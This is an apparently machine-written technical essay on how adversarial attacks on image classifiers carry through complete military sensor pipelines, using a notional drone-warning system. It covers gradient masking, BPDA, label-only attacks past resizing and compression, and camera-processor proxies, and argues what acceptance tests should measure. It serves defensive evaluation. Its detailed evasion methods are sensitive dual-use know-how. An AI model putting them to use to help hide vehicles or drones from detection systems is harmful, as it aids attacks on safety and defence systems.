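# Adversarial attacks on complete sensor-to-decision systems and on isolated classifiers: what military acceptance tests should measure

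## From sensor to decision: the parts of the system and where an attacker can act

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, often through a change that a person would overlook. The usual demonstration uses an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label. The experimenter changes the pixel values slightly and feeds them directly back into the network, which then returns a different label. Armed forces care about this because they buy systems that use such networks to find vehicles, ships and aircraft.

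Militaries always buy a classifier as part of a pipeline, the full chain from sensor through processing, model, tracking, fusion and rules to a decision or action. A classifier tested alone, with inputs fed directly to it, is called a standalone model. An attack that ruins the standalone model may do little harm to the pipeline, or more than anyone expected. This difference matters to whoever writes the acceptance test, which a system must pass before the buyer takes it into service.

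### A system that warns of drones

Suppose a base has a system that watches the sky for small drones. A camera records 25 frames a second. Its image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw sensor readings into an ordinary image by filling in colour, suppressing noise and adjusting brightness. A resizing step then shrinks the image to the size the detector accepts. The detector, a neural network, returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "drone" or "bird" and a confidence score. A tracker links detections across frames into the path of one object, and sensor fusion combines that path with radar output into one estimate. An alert rule determines whether the estimate warrants a warning, and an operator looks at the screen and decides what to do.

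Using s for the scene in front of the sensors and t for the frame number, the whole chain is a composition of functions:

- image entering the network: xₜ = R(P(C(sₜ))), for camera C, ISP P and resizing R
- detections: dₜ = D(xₜ)
- tracks: mₜ = T(mₜ₋₁, dₜ)
- fused estimate: zₜ = F(zₜ₋₁, mₜ, Q(sₜ)), where Q is the radar
- alert state: kₜ = A(kₜ₋₁, zₜ)
- operator's decision: uₜ = O(k₁, …, kₜ, xₜ)

The first two lines depend approximately on the current frame alone, although automatic exposure also uses earlier frames. From the tracker onwards, each function also takes its own previous result as input, so an error at frame 40 can still affect the result at frame 60.

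Real counter-drone equipment has the same parts in varying order. The Department of Homeland Security's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a briefing for police and fire services on countering unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), divides the work into detecting, tracking, classifying and mitigating. Some products report every object in view, including birds, and others try to report only drones, depending on how the thresholds are set. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) describes a pipeline that also ends in score fusion, thresholds and human oversight.

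The notional system relies on its camera more than many real systems do. In the Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, radar or radio sensors find the drone and cameras confirm it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *UAS Detection Technical Considerations* also treats cameras mainly as a way to validate detections. In such a system, the alert would still go out if the camera were fooled, but the operator would see a "bird" where the radar had reported something, which is a different and perhaps subtler failure. A camera that turns towards a radar cue also adds feedback, because the system's output changes what its sensors record next. A test that includes such feedback is a closed-loop test.

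### How an attacker finds the change

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to the original while the model's prediction moves to the attacker's choice. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the objective for an input x and a target label t as

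f(x, t) = max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x) − hₜ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the score that the network gives to label i. If the attacker wants a drone to pass for a bird, f is the best score among all other labels minus the score for "bird". Once f drops below zero, the network's answer is "bird".

To lower f, the attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel value. The gradient of f gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises f fastest, so the attacker moves the opposite way. Training a network already requires derivatives of its output with respect to its internal weights, and the same calculation yields derivatives with respect to the pixels. The attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change under some limit. Small changes suffice because their effects add up across many pixels. If gᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to pixel value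 i, shifting every value by ε in the direction that lowers f reduces it by roughly ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|, and a modest colour image has about a million such values.

This method requires a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the target's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the target's outputs or a substitute model. The attacker can estimate the gradient from the outputs by trying many slightly different inputs, or compute the adversarial example on the substitute, which often transfers, meaning it also works against the target. NIST calls everything between the two gray-box, such as an attack where the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

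NIST's reason for testing under white-box assumptions is that they reveal the worst case, even though they look generous to the attacker. That seems the right default for a military buyer, because an opponent may capture a unit or guess correctly that the supplier started from a public detector. NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific system or defence under test using what is known about it.

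### The attacker changes the scene

An attacker needs a way to get the altered numbers into the network. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inside attackers from outside attackers. Inside attackers tamper with the model's input or training data through malware, unauthorised access to the victim's computers or an accomplice at the victim's company. Outside attackers can only manipulate the environment or interfere with the sensors. Whoever flies a drone at the base is normally an outside attacker, who controls part of s but has no direct access to x.

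An attacker can alter s in many ways, such as painting the drone, changing its outline, flying it among birds, approaching out of the sun, shining a laser into the lens or sending false radar echoes. The earliest adversarial images existed only as digital noise. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) recounts that researchers soon printed such images, photographed the prints and found that they still worked. Attackers therefore no longer needed access to the model's input.

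It also added constraints. The attacker wants a particular x, but there may be no scene that produces it. Pierazzi and colleagues, whose own experiments concern Android malware, call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For the drone system the mapping is R(P(C(s))), and nobody can run it backwards from an image to a unique object. If the mapping is differentiable, the attacker can carry the gradient back through it to the paint on the drone. Otherwise, gradients alone are not enough and the attacker needs some form of search. Pierazzi and colleagues list further conditions that are easy to apply to the drone. It must still fly, it should not look so odd that the operator notices, and the pattern must survive processing that has nothing to do with machine learning. A change also has side effects, as when foil that alters the image may also alter the radar echo.

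The pattern also has to keep working as viewpoint, lighting and distance change; *AdvScene* (2026) adds printing artefacts and sensor noise to that list. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested how well patches survive these conditions on a task close to military surveillance, detecting cars from above. With white-box access to a YOLOv3 detector, they optimised patches to lower its highest "objectness" score (its confidence that a box contains any object), with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes. In digital images, strips laid around the car worked best and cut objectness by 85.51% on average. Outdoors, a patch on the roof, a little over a metre long, did better because it stayed consistently visible, so an attacker who relied on the digital ranking would have chosen the wrong patch. Simulating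 weather during the optimisation did not reliably help. Physical conditions weakened the attack, but the roof patch still worked. However, Woo and Lee measured only the detector's score, and a lower score does not establish that a complete system would miss a warning.

### Two ways to count success

The component-level success rate is the share of inputs or video frames on which an attack makes the model wrong. The system-level success rate is the share of complete runs in which an attack changes the system's final decision or behaviour. For the drone system, these are the share of frames the model gets wrong because of the attack and the share of approaches that end with the wrong warning because of it.

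An example with invented numbers shows how much an attack's success rate can differ between the component and the system. The example omits the tracker and the radar. The alert rule divides the video into blocks of ten frames and raises the alarm if any block contains at least three detections. A drone crosses the view in ten seconds, or 25 blocks. Without an attack, the detector finds it in every frame. A painted pattern hides it in 90% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. Each block then has a 7% chance of containing at least three detections, so the probability that the drone crosses without raising the alarm is 0.93²⁵, or about 16%. The attack's success rate is therefore 90% per frame at component level and about 16% per crossing at system level.

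The rule that compensates for missed detections also amplifies the effect of false ones, which helps an attacker who wants to cause false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a trick that makes a phantom drone appear in only 10% of frames sets off the alarm in 84% of runs.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent between frames, which probably doesn't hold in real attacks because distance and angle change slowly from one frame to the next. The alarm always sounds if the painted pattern fails for one unbroken second, but never sounds if it fails in exactly one frame of every ten. The drone is hidden in 90% of frames in both cases, so a component-level rate can't be converted into a system-level one without knowing when the errors occur and how the later stages handle them.

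Errors can also spread in ways that a count of wrong labels would miss. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise the SlowTrack attack, which floods a car's detector with fake boxes to slow detection and tracking. It caused crashes with a 95% success rate. The equivalent for the base would be a correct warning that arrives too late.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found both filtering and spreading in the same fusion models. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data and measured mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, where 1 is perfect.

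| Fusion model | Camera disturbed: weakest vertical motion blur tested | Radar disturbed: 70% of points removed |
|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | 0.363 → 0.290 | 0.380 → 0.370 |
| CRN | 0.473 → 0.407 | 0.575 → 0.559 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the order of processing. These models typically propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal, giving doubtful points low weight. This matching step filters out most bad radar data, while bad camera data passes into every later step. However, the disturbances were generic, not tuned to the matching step. An attacker who knew the matching rule might place false radar points exactly where the rule accepts them. In a drone-warning system that starts from radar, the radar could well be the weak side instead.

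System-level measurements are scarce. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for self-driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that about a quarter of published work included any system-level evaluation, and only 7.4% of work on camera object detection did. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed 9,748 papers to 21 that attacked a learned model and reported a failure of the whole vehicle, 18 on cars and three on drones. The structure of the pipeline carries over to military systems, but the numbers may not, because a car approaches a stop sign along a road that the car's designers anticipated, whereas an enemy chooses both the target's appearance and its route.

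Sensors also miss drones when they are not under attack. In one Homeland Security test of a radar paired with a camera, the radar detected the drone on 67 of 112 opportunities and the camera on 57. A miss during an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked, unless the tester knows how often the system misses the same drone on the same path without an attack.

### Steps that block the gradient

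An attacker who wants to change the final decision would like the gradient of that decision with respect to the scene. By the chain rule, this is the product of the derivatives of all the stages, and one factor of zero wipes out the product. Several ordinary steps have a derivative that is zero or undefined:

- **Rounding.** The ISP stores brightness as whole numbers. A tiny change in the light usually leaves the stored number as it was, and occasionally makes it jump.
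- **Thresholds.** If the detector discards boxes that score below 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 has no effect downstream and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 deletes the box.
- **Matching of detections to tracks.** The tracker pairs each new box with an existing path. The pairing stays fixed as the box moves, then switches all at once.
- **Counting.** Three detections in ten frames is a whole number compared with another whole number.
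- **Hand-written rules.** "Ignore anything slower than a set speed" is a branch in a program, with no slope on either side.

The maker of the image signal processor (ISP) also seldom publishes how it works, so an attacker may be unable to compute the processor's derivative even where one exists.

None of this shows that the system is safe. Gradient masking is apparent robustness that occurs when the attacker's gradients are missing or misleading but successful attacks still exist. An attacker can get past the threshold, for example, by following the gradient of the smooth score that feeds it and pushing that score from 0.9 to below 0.5. For harder steps, the attacker can run the real step forwards but compute gradients through a smooth substitute (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA), or train a differentiable network to imitate the step (a proxy model).

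Most published attacks do not target the whole pipeline. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that the most common assumption was white-box knowledge of the model and black-box knowledge of the system around it. Such an attacker optimises against the detector and hopes that the error carries through to the decision. When it does not, the tracker and the rules may have provided real protection, or the attacker may never have tried to defeat them. A low system-level success rate could result from either, so a buyer who sees one needs to find out how large the gap is between the component-level and system-level rates, and whether it remains when the attacker knows the pipeline.

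## Non-differentiable defences broken in 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Their designers had argued that all nine withstood white-box attackers, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

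The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, in line with what their designers had reported. Most of the other defences had scored higher than that in their designers' tests. The table shows the share of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly, first in the designers' tests and then in the new ones.

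| Defence | What it does to the image | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of on-off switches | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image, coarsens its colours or rebuilds it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
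| PixelDefend | Shifts the image towards ones that a generative model scores as probable | 46% | 9% |

Accuracy also fell to 0% for a defence that randomly switches off neurons, and to 5% for a method of detecting adversarial images that its inventors had not meant as a defence. Defense-GAN was the one defence that broke only partially. It redraws a handwritten digit with a generative network before classifying it, and it still classified 55% correctly under attack.

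Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack from about 50% to 30% at the same limit. The designers had generated their training images with a weak attack, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

The gradients were unusable for different reasons. Switches and compression have no useful derivative. Random steps give a different gradient on every run, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over that many random choices as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run long internal loops, and the derivative through such a loop tends to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

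All these attacks changed the pixel values of digital images directly, in most tests by at most about 8 of 256 brightness levels, which someone painting a drone cannot do. The results therefore don't show that a physical attack would get through the same processing steps. However, the same testing mistake would be easy to make with a complete camera system. Nearly every camera rounds brightness values and many video links compress their frames, so a supplier could honestly report that this processing stops a standard gradient attack when it only hides the gradient.

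### Forwards through the real step, backwards through a substitute

For steps without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA. Write g for the awkward step and f for the classifier, so that the system computes f(g(x)). The attack repeats four operations:

1. Run the current input x through the real g and then through f, and record the score.
2. Compute the gradient of f at g(x), the image that the classifier actually received.
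3. Carry that gradient back to x through a smooth function that resembles g.
4. Move x a little in the resulting direction, stay within the permitted change, and start again with the real g.

Many defences change the image only slightly, because otherwise the classifier would stop working on ordinary images. For these, g(x) ≈ x, and the substitute can simply be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The gradient then passes back as it is:

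∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Athalye and colleagues used the identity against JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. For thermometer encoding they replaced each on-off switch with a ramp.

A system with two inputs shows how BPDA works. The system rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and subtracts the second rounded value from the first to get a score. Its decision flips if the score rises above −0.25. Inputs of 0.30 and 0.70 round to 0.25 and 0.75, so the score is −0.5. Because of the rounding, the true gradient is zero, and an ordinary gradient attack leaves the inputs unchanged. BPDA treats the rounding as the identity in the backward pass, which gives a slope of +1 for the first input and −1 for the second. Moving each input by 0.1 in the direction of its slope produces 0.40 and 0.60. Both round to 0.50, so the score rises to 0 and the decision flips.

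With steps of 0.01 instead, the score stays at −0.5 for seven steps and jumps to 0 on the eighth. A tester who gave up because the score wasn't moving would have called this system robust. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 iterations.

Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the real step with the smooth version in both directions failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. The toy system suggests one reason. Suppose the first input starts at 0.27. One step of 0.1 gives 0.37 and 0.60, which differ by −0.23, so an attacker who uses only the smooth version believes the decision has flipped and stops. The real system rounds these values to 0.25 and 0.50, scores exactly −0.25 and does not flip. An attacker who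 runs the real rounding forwards sees this, takes one more step and succeeds.

A substitute can also follow the real step more closely than the identity does. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced rounding with a weighted average of all the permitted levels c₁, …, cₖ:

g(x) = Σ cₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|)

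Levels close to x get the most weight in the average, which approaches true rounding as α grows. On photographs of German traffic signs, attacks cut an undefended network's accuracy from 97% to 8%. Rounding to eight levels raised accuracy under attack only to 18%. Rounding to two levels raised it to 32% but lowered accuracy on unattacked signs to 62%.

On handwritten digits, by contrast, rounding each pixel to pure black or white raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75% and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Most pixels in these images are already close to 0 or 1, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, which was too little to push most of them across the rounding threshold of 0.5. Chen and colleagues could certify that no attack within a given limit would work on some of the digit images. A step without a gradient can therefore give real protection if the data fall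 into well-separated groups. Aerial photographs of vehicles on grass or sand probably resemble the traffic signs more than the digits.

The same technique might extend to later parts of a pipeline. In the drone-warning system, the alert rule counts detections, and an attacker could use the real count in the forward pass and the sum of the detector's confidence scores in the backward pass. If the attacker does not know how a step works, they need a proxy model or queries instead.

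### When the substitute is a bad one

BPDA depends on the substitute sloping roughly the same way as the real step. If the toy system turned the image into a negative before rounding it, using the identity as the substitute would push both inputs in exactly the wrong direction, and the attacker would need 1 − x instead.

Long chains of operations are harder because the gradient is a product of one factor per operation. If each of a hundred factors is 2% too large, the product is about seven times too large. If the errors differ between pixels, the gradient also points in the wrong direction.

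Diffusion purifiers have both problems. They add random noise to the image, then use a generative network to remove it in many small steps, to try to remove the attacker's pattern as well. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three of these purifiers against two attacks. One attack treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, and the other computed gradients through a stand-in for the purification process. Both averaged over random draws. The figures are accuracy under attack on small colour photographs.

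| Purifier | BPDA with the identity | Gradients through a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.90% | 47.98% |
| GDMP | 79.88% | 36.72% |
| GNS | 88.40% | 56.05% |

The DiffPure paper reported 71.29% accuracy under attack. *ADBM* (2024) lowered that to 45.83% by using full gradients, more averaging and more steps. A tester who instead used BPDA, knowing it only as "replace the step with the identity", would have overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by 34 percentage points relative to the *ADBM* figure.

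Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared how different purifiers change an unattacked image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression left it nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers altered its structure. Attacks succeeded more often against the purifiers that changed the image less. Identity-based BPDA fooled the classifier 78% of the time behind a simple averaging filter, 54% behind JPEG and 16% behind the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

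This still matters for current defences. *NADD* (2026) describes purifiers that take several hundred steps, for which full gradients require a lot of computation and less demanding methods are inexact. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests a new purifier against a white-box attacker who uses BPDA with 20 and 200 steps. Extra attack steps average out small gradient errors, but they can't correct for a substitute whose gradient consistently points the wrong way.

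Some designers have set out to break BPDA's assumption. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, proposed that a preprocessing step should change the image a lot and at random, have no derivative, and leave the classifier's answers intact. Their best version compresses the image with a modified form of JPEG, then stretches and squeezes it along a random grid, dropping some pixels. In a test on 100 images, BPDA with averaging succeeded on only 7%, and the classifier kept 58% accuracy.

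Those two numbers measure different things. Qiu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier returned the wrong label the attacker had chosen. An accuracy of 58% means that the classifier mislabelled 42% of the images, and any wrong label may be enough for someone hiding a vehicle.

Qiu and colleagues then tried a cruder attack. They ignored the compression, optimised against the random distortion alone and kept testing the results on the full defence until one worked. This succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000, which took about 20 hours. They judged that this took too much computation to be practical, and showed that when the defence compressed images a second time, 10,000 rounds were not enough to reach 70%. Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning, because making an attack take more computation does not make a defence more robust.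 *Keep It Real* (2025) likewise argues that a defence is not genuinely robust if its gradients are merely hard to compute. The objection seems right for a military system, because an opponent can prepare a pattern months before using it, and 20 hours on a server with four graphics cards is a minor obstacle.

### Signs that the gradient is masked

Masking has remained common. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, name masked and obfuscated gradients as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

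- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many. The longer attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more. Images that fooled a different network cut the adversarially trained thermometer defence to 67% accuracy, while its designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
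- The attack falls short of 100% success with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker who may replace the whole image should always win, yet the designers of Defense-GAN fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time in such a test.
- Random changes within the limit fool the model where the gradient attack finds nothing.
- A much larger limit on the change does not bring much more success.

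The toy system shows the fourth sign. If the attacker changes each input by a random amount of up to 0.1, each has a one-in-eight chance of rounding to 0.50. The decision flips only when both do, which happens on average once in 64 tries, whereas the ordinary gradient attack never succeeds. But if ten inputs had to do so at once, the chance would be about one in a billion. Random search in a real image can therefore expose masking when it succeeds, but its failure is very weak evidence of safety.

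Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case, but it is still useful for checking results that look strong. Qiu and colleagues reached 90% with an attack that ignored half of their own defence, and 7% with one that supposedly took all of it into account. This gap resembles the second sign on the list.

### A separate attack for each defence

After 2018, designers began routinely testing defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, one third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which the designers had tested against adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

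Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. In many cases the designers had tested their defence with an unchanged attack that had broken an earlier one. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each defence's code, guessed which part made it resist attacks, and targeted that part with the simplest attack that might succeed. Sometimes an attack that used only the model's outputs worked better than one that used gradients. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

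They found that in several of the thirteen tests, the attacker maximised a quantity that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. This problem matters especially for pipelines. For example, lowering a drone detector's average confidence may not stop the alarm, because the average can fall a long way and still leave the three high-confidence frames that set it off.

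AI agents can now write some of the attacks that experts used to write by hand, although each defence still gets its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of 51 published defence implementations and asked for working attacks, counting a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half the original. The best agent made 22 of the 51 differentiable and broke 11. When a defence had a gradient that didn't help the attack, the agent never found a fix. In the paper's later version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set of simplified classroom versions. Those agents ran on models from 2025 and earlier, so current ones can probably do more.

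Wang and colleagues found a different exception, in which one attack worked against a whole family of defences. They optimised images against a single diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them on eight purifiers not used in the optimisation. The images fooled the classifier between 58% and 96% of the time, depending on the purifier. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same throughout and had not been adversarially trained, and the changes were again digital. Within those limits, keeping the exact purifier secret gave little protection, because an opponent who guessed the general type could develop the attack on a public purifier of that type.

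## Image resizing and camera processors ahead of a classifier

The attackers in the previous cases mostly had the defence's code and could run every step themselves. An enemy who faces a fielded camera system may not know how it resizes images or how its image signal processor (ISP) works. Ordinary steps like these often weaken attacks that were not designed for them. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that read a screenshot and output the point where a software agent should click. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model, and from 73% to below 17% on another. However, the attack was not designed for either step, and the paper warns that the result does not establish robustness against one that is.

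### An attacker who sees only the label

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied an attacker who can send images to a system and sees only the label it returns. The attacker starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original photograph, stopping just before the system returns the right label. To find a good direction, the attacker sends many copies with small random changes and notes which flip the label.

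Sitawarin and colleagues tested attacks on a public image classifier, allowing each attack 5,000 queries per photograph. They measured the distance between the final image and the original as the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel value, with black as 0 and full brightness as 1. A smaller distance means a stronger attack. An established attack called HopSkipJump reached an average distance of 3.7 on the standalone model. When the researchers added a single step that shrank the image from 1,024 pixels across to 224, the distance for the same attack rose to 28.5, over seven times as large.

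The attack does worse because it wastes its queries. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest method, keeps one pixel from each block, or about 5% of the pixels when an image shrinks from 1,024 to 224 pixels across. The attacker's changes to the other 95% never reach the network but still count towards the distance. Sitawarin and colleagues checked this explanation on cropping. Trimming an image from 256 to 224 pixels across should increase the distance by 14% (a factor of 256/224), and they measured increases of 8–16%.

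The same arithmetic predicts that resizing will increase the distance by a factor of 1,024/224, or 4.6. Once the attack was tuned to the system, the distance was 16.5 with resizing and 3.6 without it, which matches the prediction. The rest of the sevenfold gap came from HopSkipJump's default settings, which suited the standalone model but not the system. Rounding brightness to 256 levels, as is standard in ordinary image files, raised the distance to 29.1 at default settings but only to 5.0 after tuning. A tester who ran a published attack on a complete system without tuning the attack could easily mistake the effect of poor settings for robustness.

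The distance measure also exaggerates the protection from resizing. The larger image has 21 times as many pixels, so a distance of 16.5 in it means about the same typical change per pixel as 3.6 in the small image. A person comparing the two images might see no sign that resizing had made the attack harder.

### Identifying the step

An attacker can avoid the waste by finding out which step the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking:

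1. Take two images that get different labels. Mix their pixels, see which label the mixture gets, and let it replace the image with that label. Repeat until the two differ in one pixel by one brightness level. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a step, such as "bilinear resizing to 224 pixels". On your own computer, alter both images in ways that this step would erase completely.
3. Send the altered images. If the guess is right, the network receives exactly what it received before, and the two labels still differ. If the guess is wrong, some of the alteration gets through. The two images sit so close to the boundary between labels that it will probably push both to the same side.

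The attacker repeats the third step with new alterations until the chance of accepting a wrong guess is at most 1%. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on classifiers that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a JPEG quality setting took 70. Identifying a resizing step took 632 when the output could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels across, but 49 when they limited the guesses to common sizes. The attacker makes these queries once and can then attack any number of images.

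### Two ways past a known step

In the simpler remedy, the attacker shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels before sending any queries. The system doesn't resize images of that size, so the attack runs as it would on the standalone model. The attacker then needs a large image that shrinks to the small adversarial one.

Many large images do, and the attacker wants the one closest to the original photograph. The usual resizing methods are linear: if xₒ is the original image written as one long column of pixel values, the small image is xₘ = Mxₒ for some matrix of weights M. To turn xₘ into the adversarial image xₘ′, the attacker needs a change δ to the original such that

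Mδ = xₘ′ − xₘ

This system has more unknowns than equations. Its smallest solution gives the adversarial image at full size:

xₒ′ = xₒ + M⁺(xₘ′ − xₘ), where M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of M. Every other solution is the smallest solution plus a change that M maps to zero. This change is perpendicular to the smallest solution, so adding it makes the total longer.

Suppose M averages four pixels into one, and the attacker needs to raise the average by 0.1. M is then a row of four quarters and M⁺ a column of four ones, so the formula raises each pixel by 0.1, for a total distance of 0.2. Raising a single pixel by 0.4 would have the same effect at twice the distance. With nearest-neighbour resizing, M⁺ applies the changes only to the pixels that the resizing keeps.

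Rounding and JPEG compression need a different remedy because their outputs move in jumps, and an attacker can't search smoothly among them. Here the attacker keeps working on the original image x, but passes each randomly altered copy through the known step t before sending it. Changes that t would erase are gone before they cost a query. If u is a random direction and α a small step size, the attacker replaces u with

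u′ = [t(x + αu) − t(x)] / ‖t(x + αu) − t(x)‖

and averages these directions over many queries, with a plus sign where the label came back wrong and a minus sign where it came back right. This estimates the gradient at the network's input. The attacker carries it back to the original image through a smooth version of t, much as in BPDA.

The table gives average distances for HopSkipJump after tuning. The adapted attack uses the first remedy for cropping and resizing and the second for rounding and JPEG.

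| Step before the network | Any wrong label: ordinary attack | Any wrong label: adapted | Chosen wrong label: ordinary attack | Chosen wrong label: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 38.2 | 32.9 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 | 153.4 | 33.3 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 188.4 | 50.3 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 | 171.6 | 40.6 |
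| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 | 63.7 | 39.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 63.2 | 25.1 |

For cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, the adapted attack works about as well as it does on the standalone model. Bilinear and bicubic resizing still give a little protection, because they average neighbouring pixels and the attacker has to change several input pixels to alter one output pixel. With JPEG compression, the adapted attack needs less than half the change it needs on the standalone model to produce any wrong label, and about a fifth less to produce a chosen one. The compression may be helping the attacker, because rounding can turn a tiny change that just crosses a threshold into a full step before it reaches the network.

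In tests with up to 50,000 queries, the ordinary attack's distance stopped falling after about 10,000 queries and never got as low as the adapted attack's.

Sitawarin and colleagues write that their attacks recover the same efficacy as attacking the model alone. Their results support this for single preprocessing steps, but less so for several in a row, as in a real camera system. With resizing, cropping and JPEG combined, an ordinary attack needed an average distance of 283.1 to produce a chosen wrong label, and an attacker who knew all three steps still needed 153.7. The same base attack, QEBA, needed 19.1 on the standalone model. Compression by a neural network also kept much of its effect (25.1 with the ordinary attack, 15.8 with the adapted one). They also note that small amounts of random noise in the input had hindered every existing label-only attack. Part of the protection therefore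 survived their best label-only attack, although a white-box attacker might do better.

Resizing can also give an attacker another way to fool the classifier. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker hides a second picture in the few pixels that determine the shrunken image, so that a person sees one thing at full size and the network receives another. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined this with a label-only attack on the network behind the resizing step. They found that most defences against image-scaling attacks failed against the combination, and they demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service.

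These attacks all submit thousands of digital files for each image they attack. An attacker can't do the same physically by flying a drone past a base 5,000 times to see which paint scheme changes the label. An enemy with a captured unit might be able to feed images into it, and the buyer's own testers can. The testers' job is also easier because the supplier can tell them the resizing method, which lets them compute gradients directly through that step, M.

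### A camera processor with unknown internals

Guessing and checking works when there is a short list of likely steps, but no such list exists for an image signal processor (ISP), which has many stages, each with its own settings. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked two hardware ISPs, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Intel Movidius Myriad 2. They treated both as black boxes but knew the classifier behind them, which they had retrained on images from the processors so that it worked well with each.

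Phan and colleagues could in principle have estimated the gradient by queries, but they called this impractical. Query attacks take a few thousand images for each adversarial example, and they needed three seconds to capture and process one image, or five seconds if the lens was part of the attack. At those speeds, each example would take a few hours. This would slow down a researcher who wants statistics on a thousand images more than it would an enemy who needs one pattern.

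The researchers instead trained a neural network as a proxy for the camera processor. They ran 4,200 raw images through the real processor and trained the network to reproduce its output from the same raw images, minimising the average difference in pixel value. The proxy's output looked almost the same as the real processor's, but attacks computed from the proxy's gradients often failed on the real processor.

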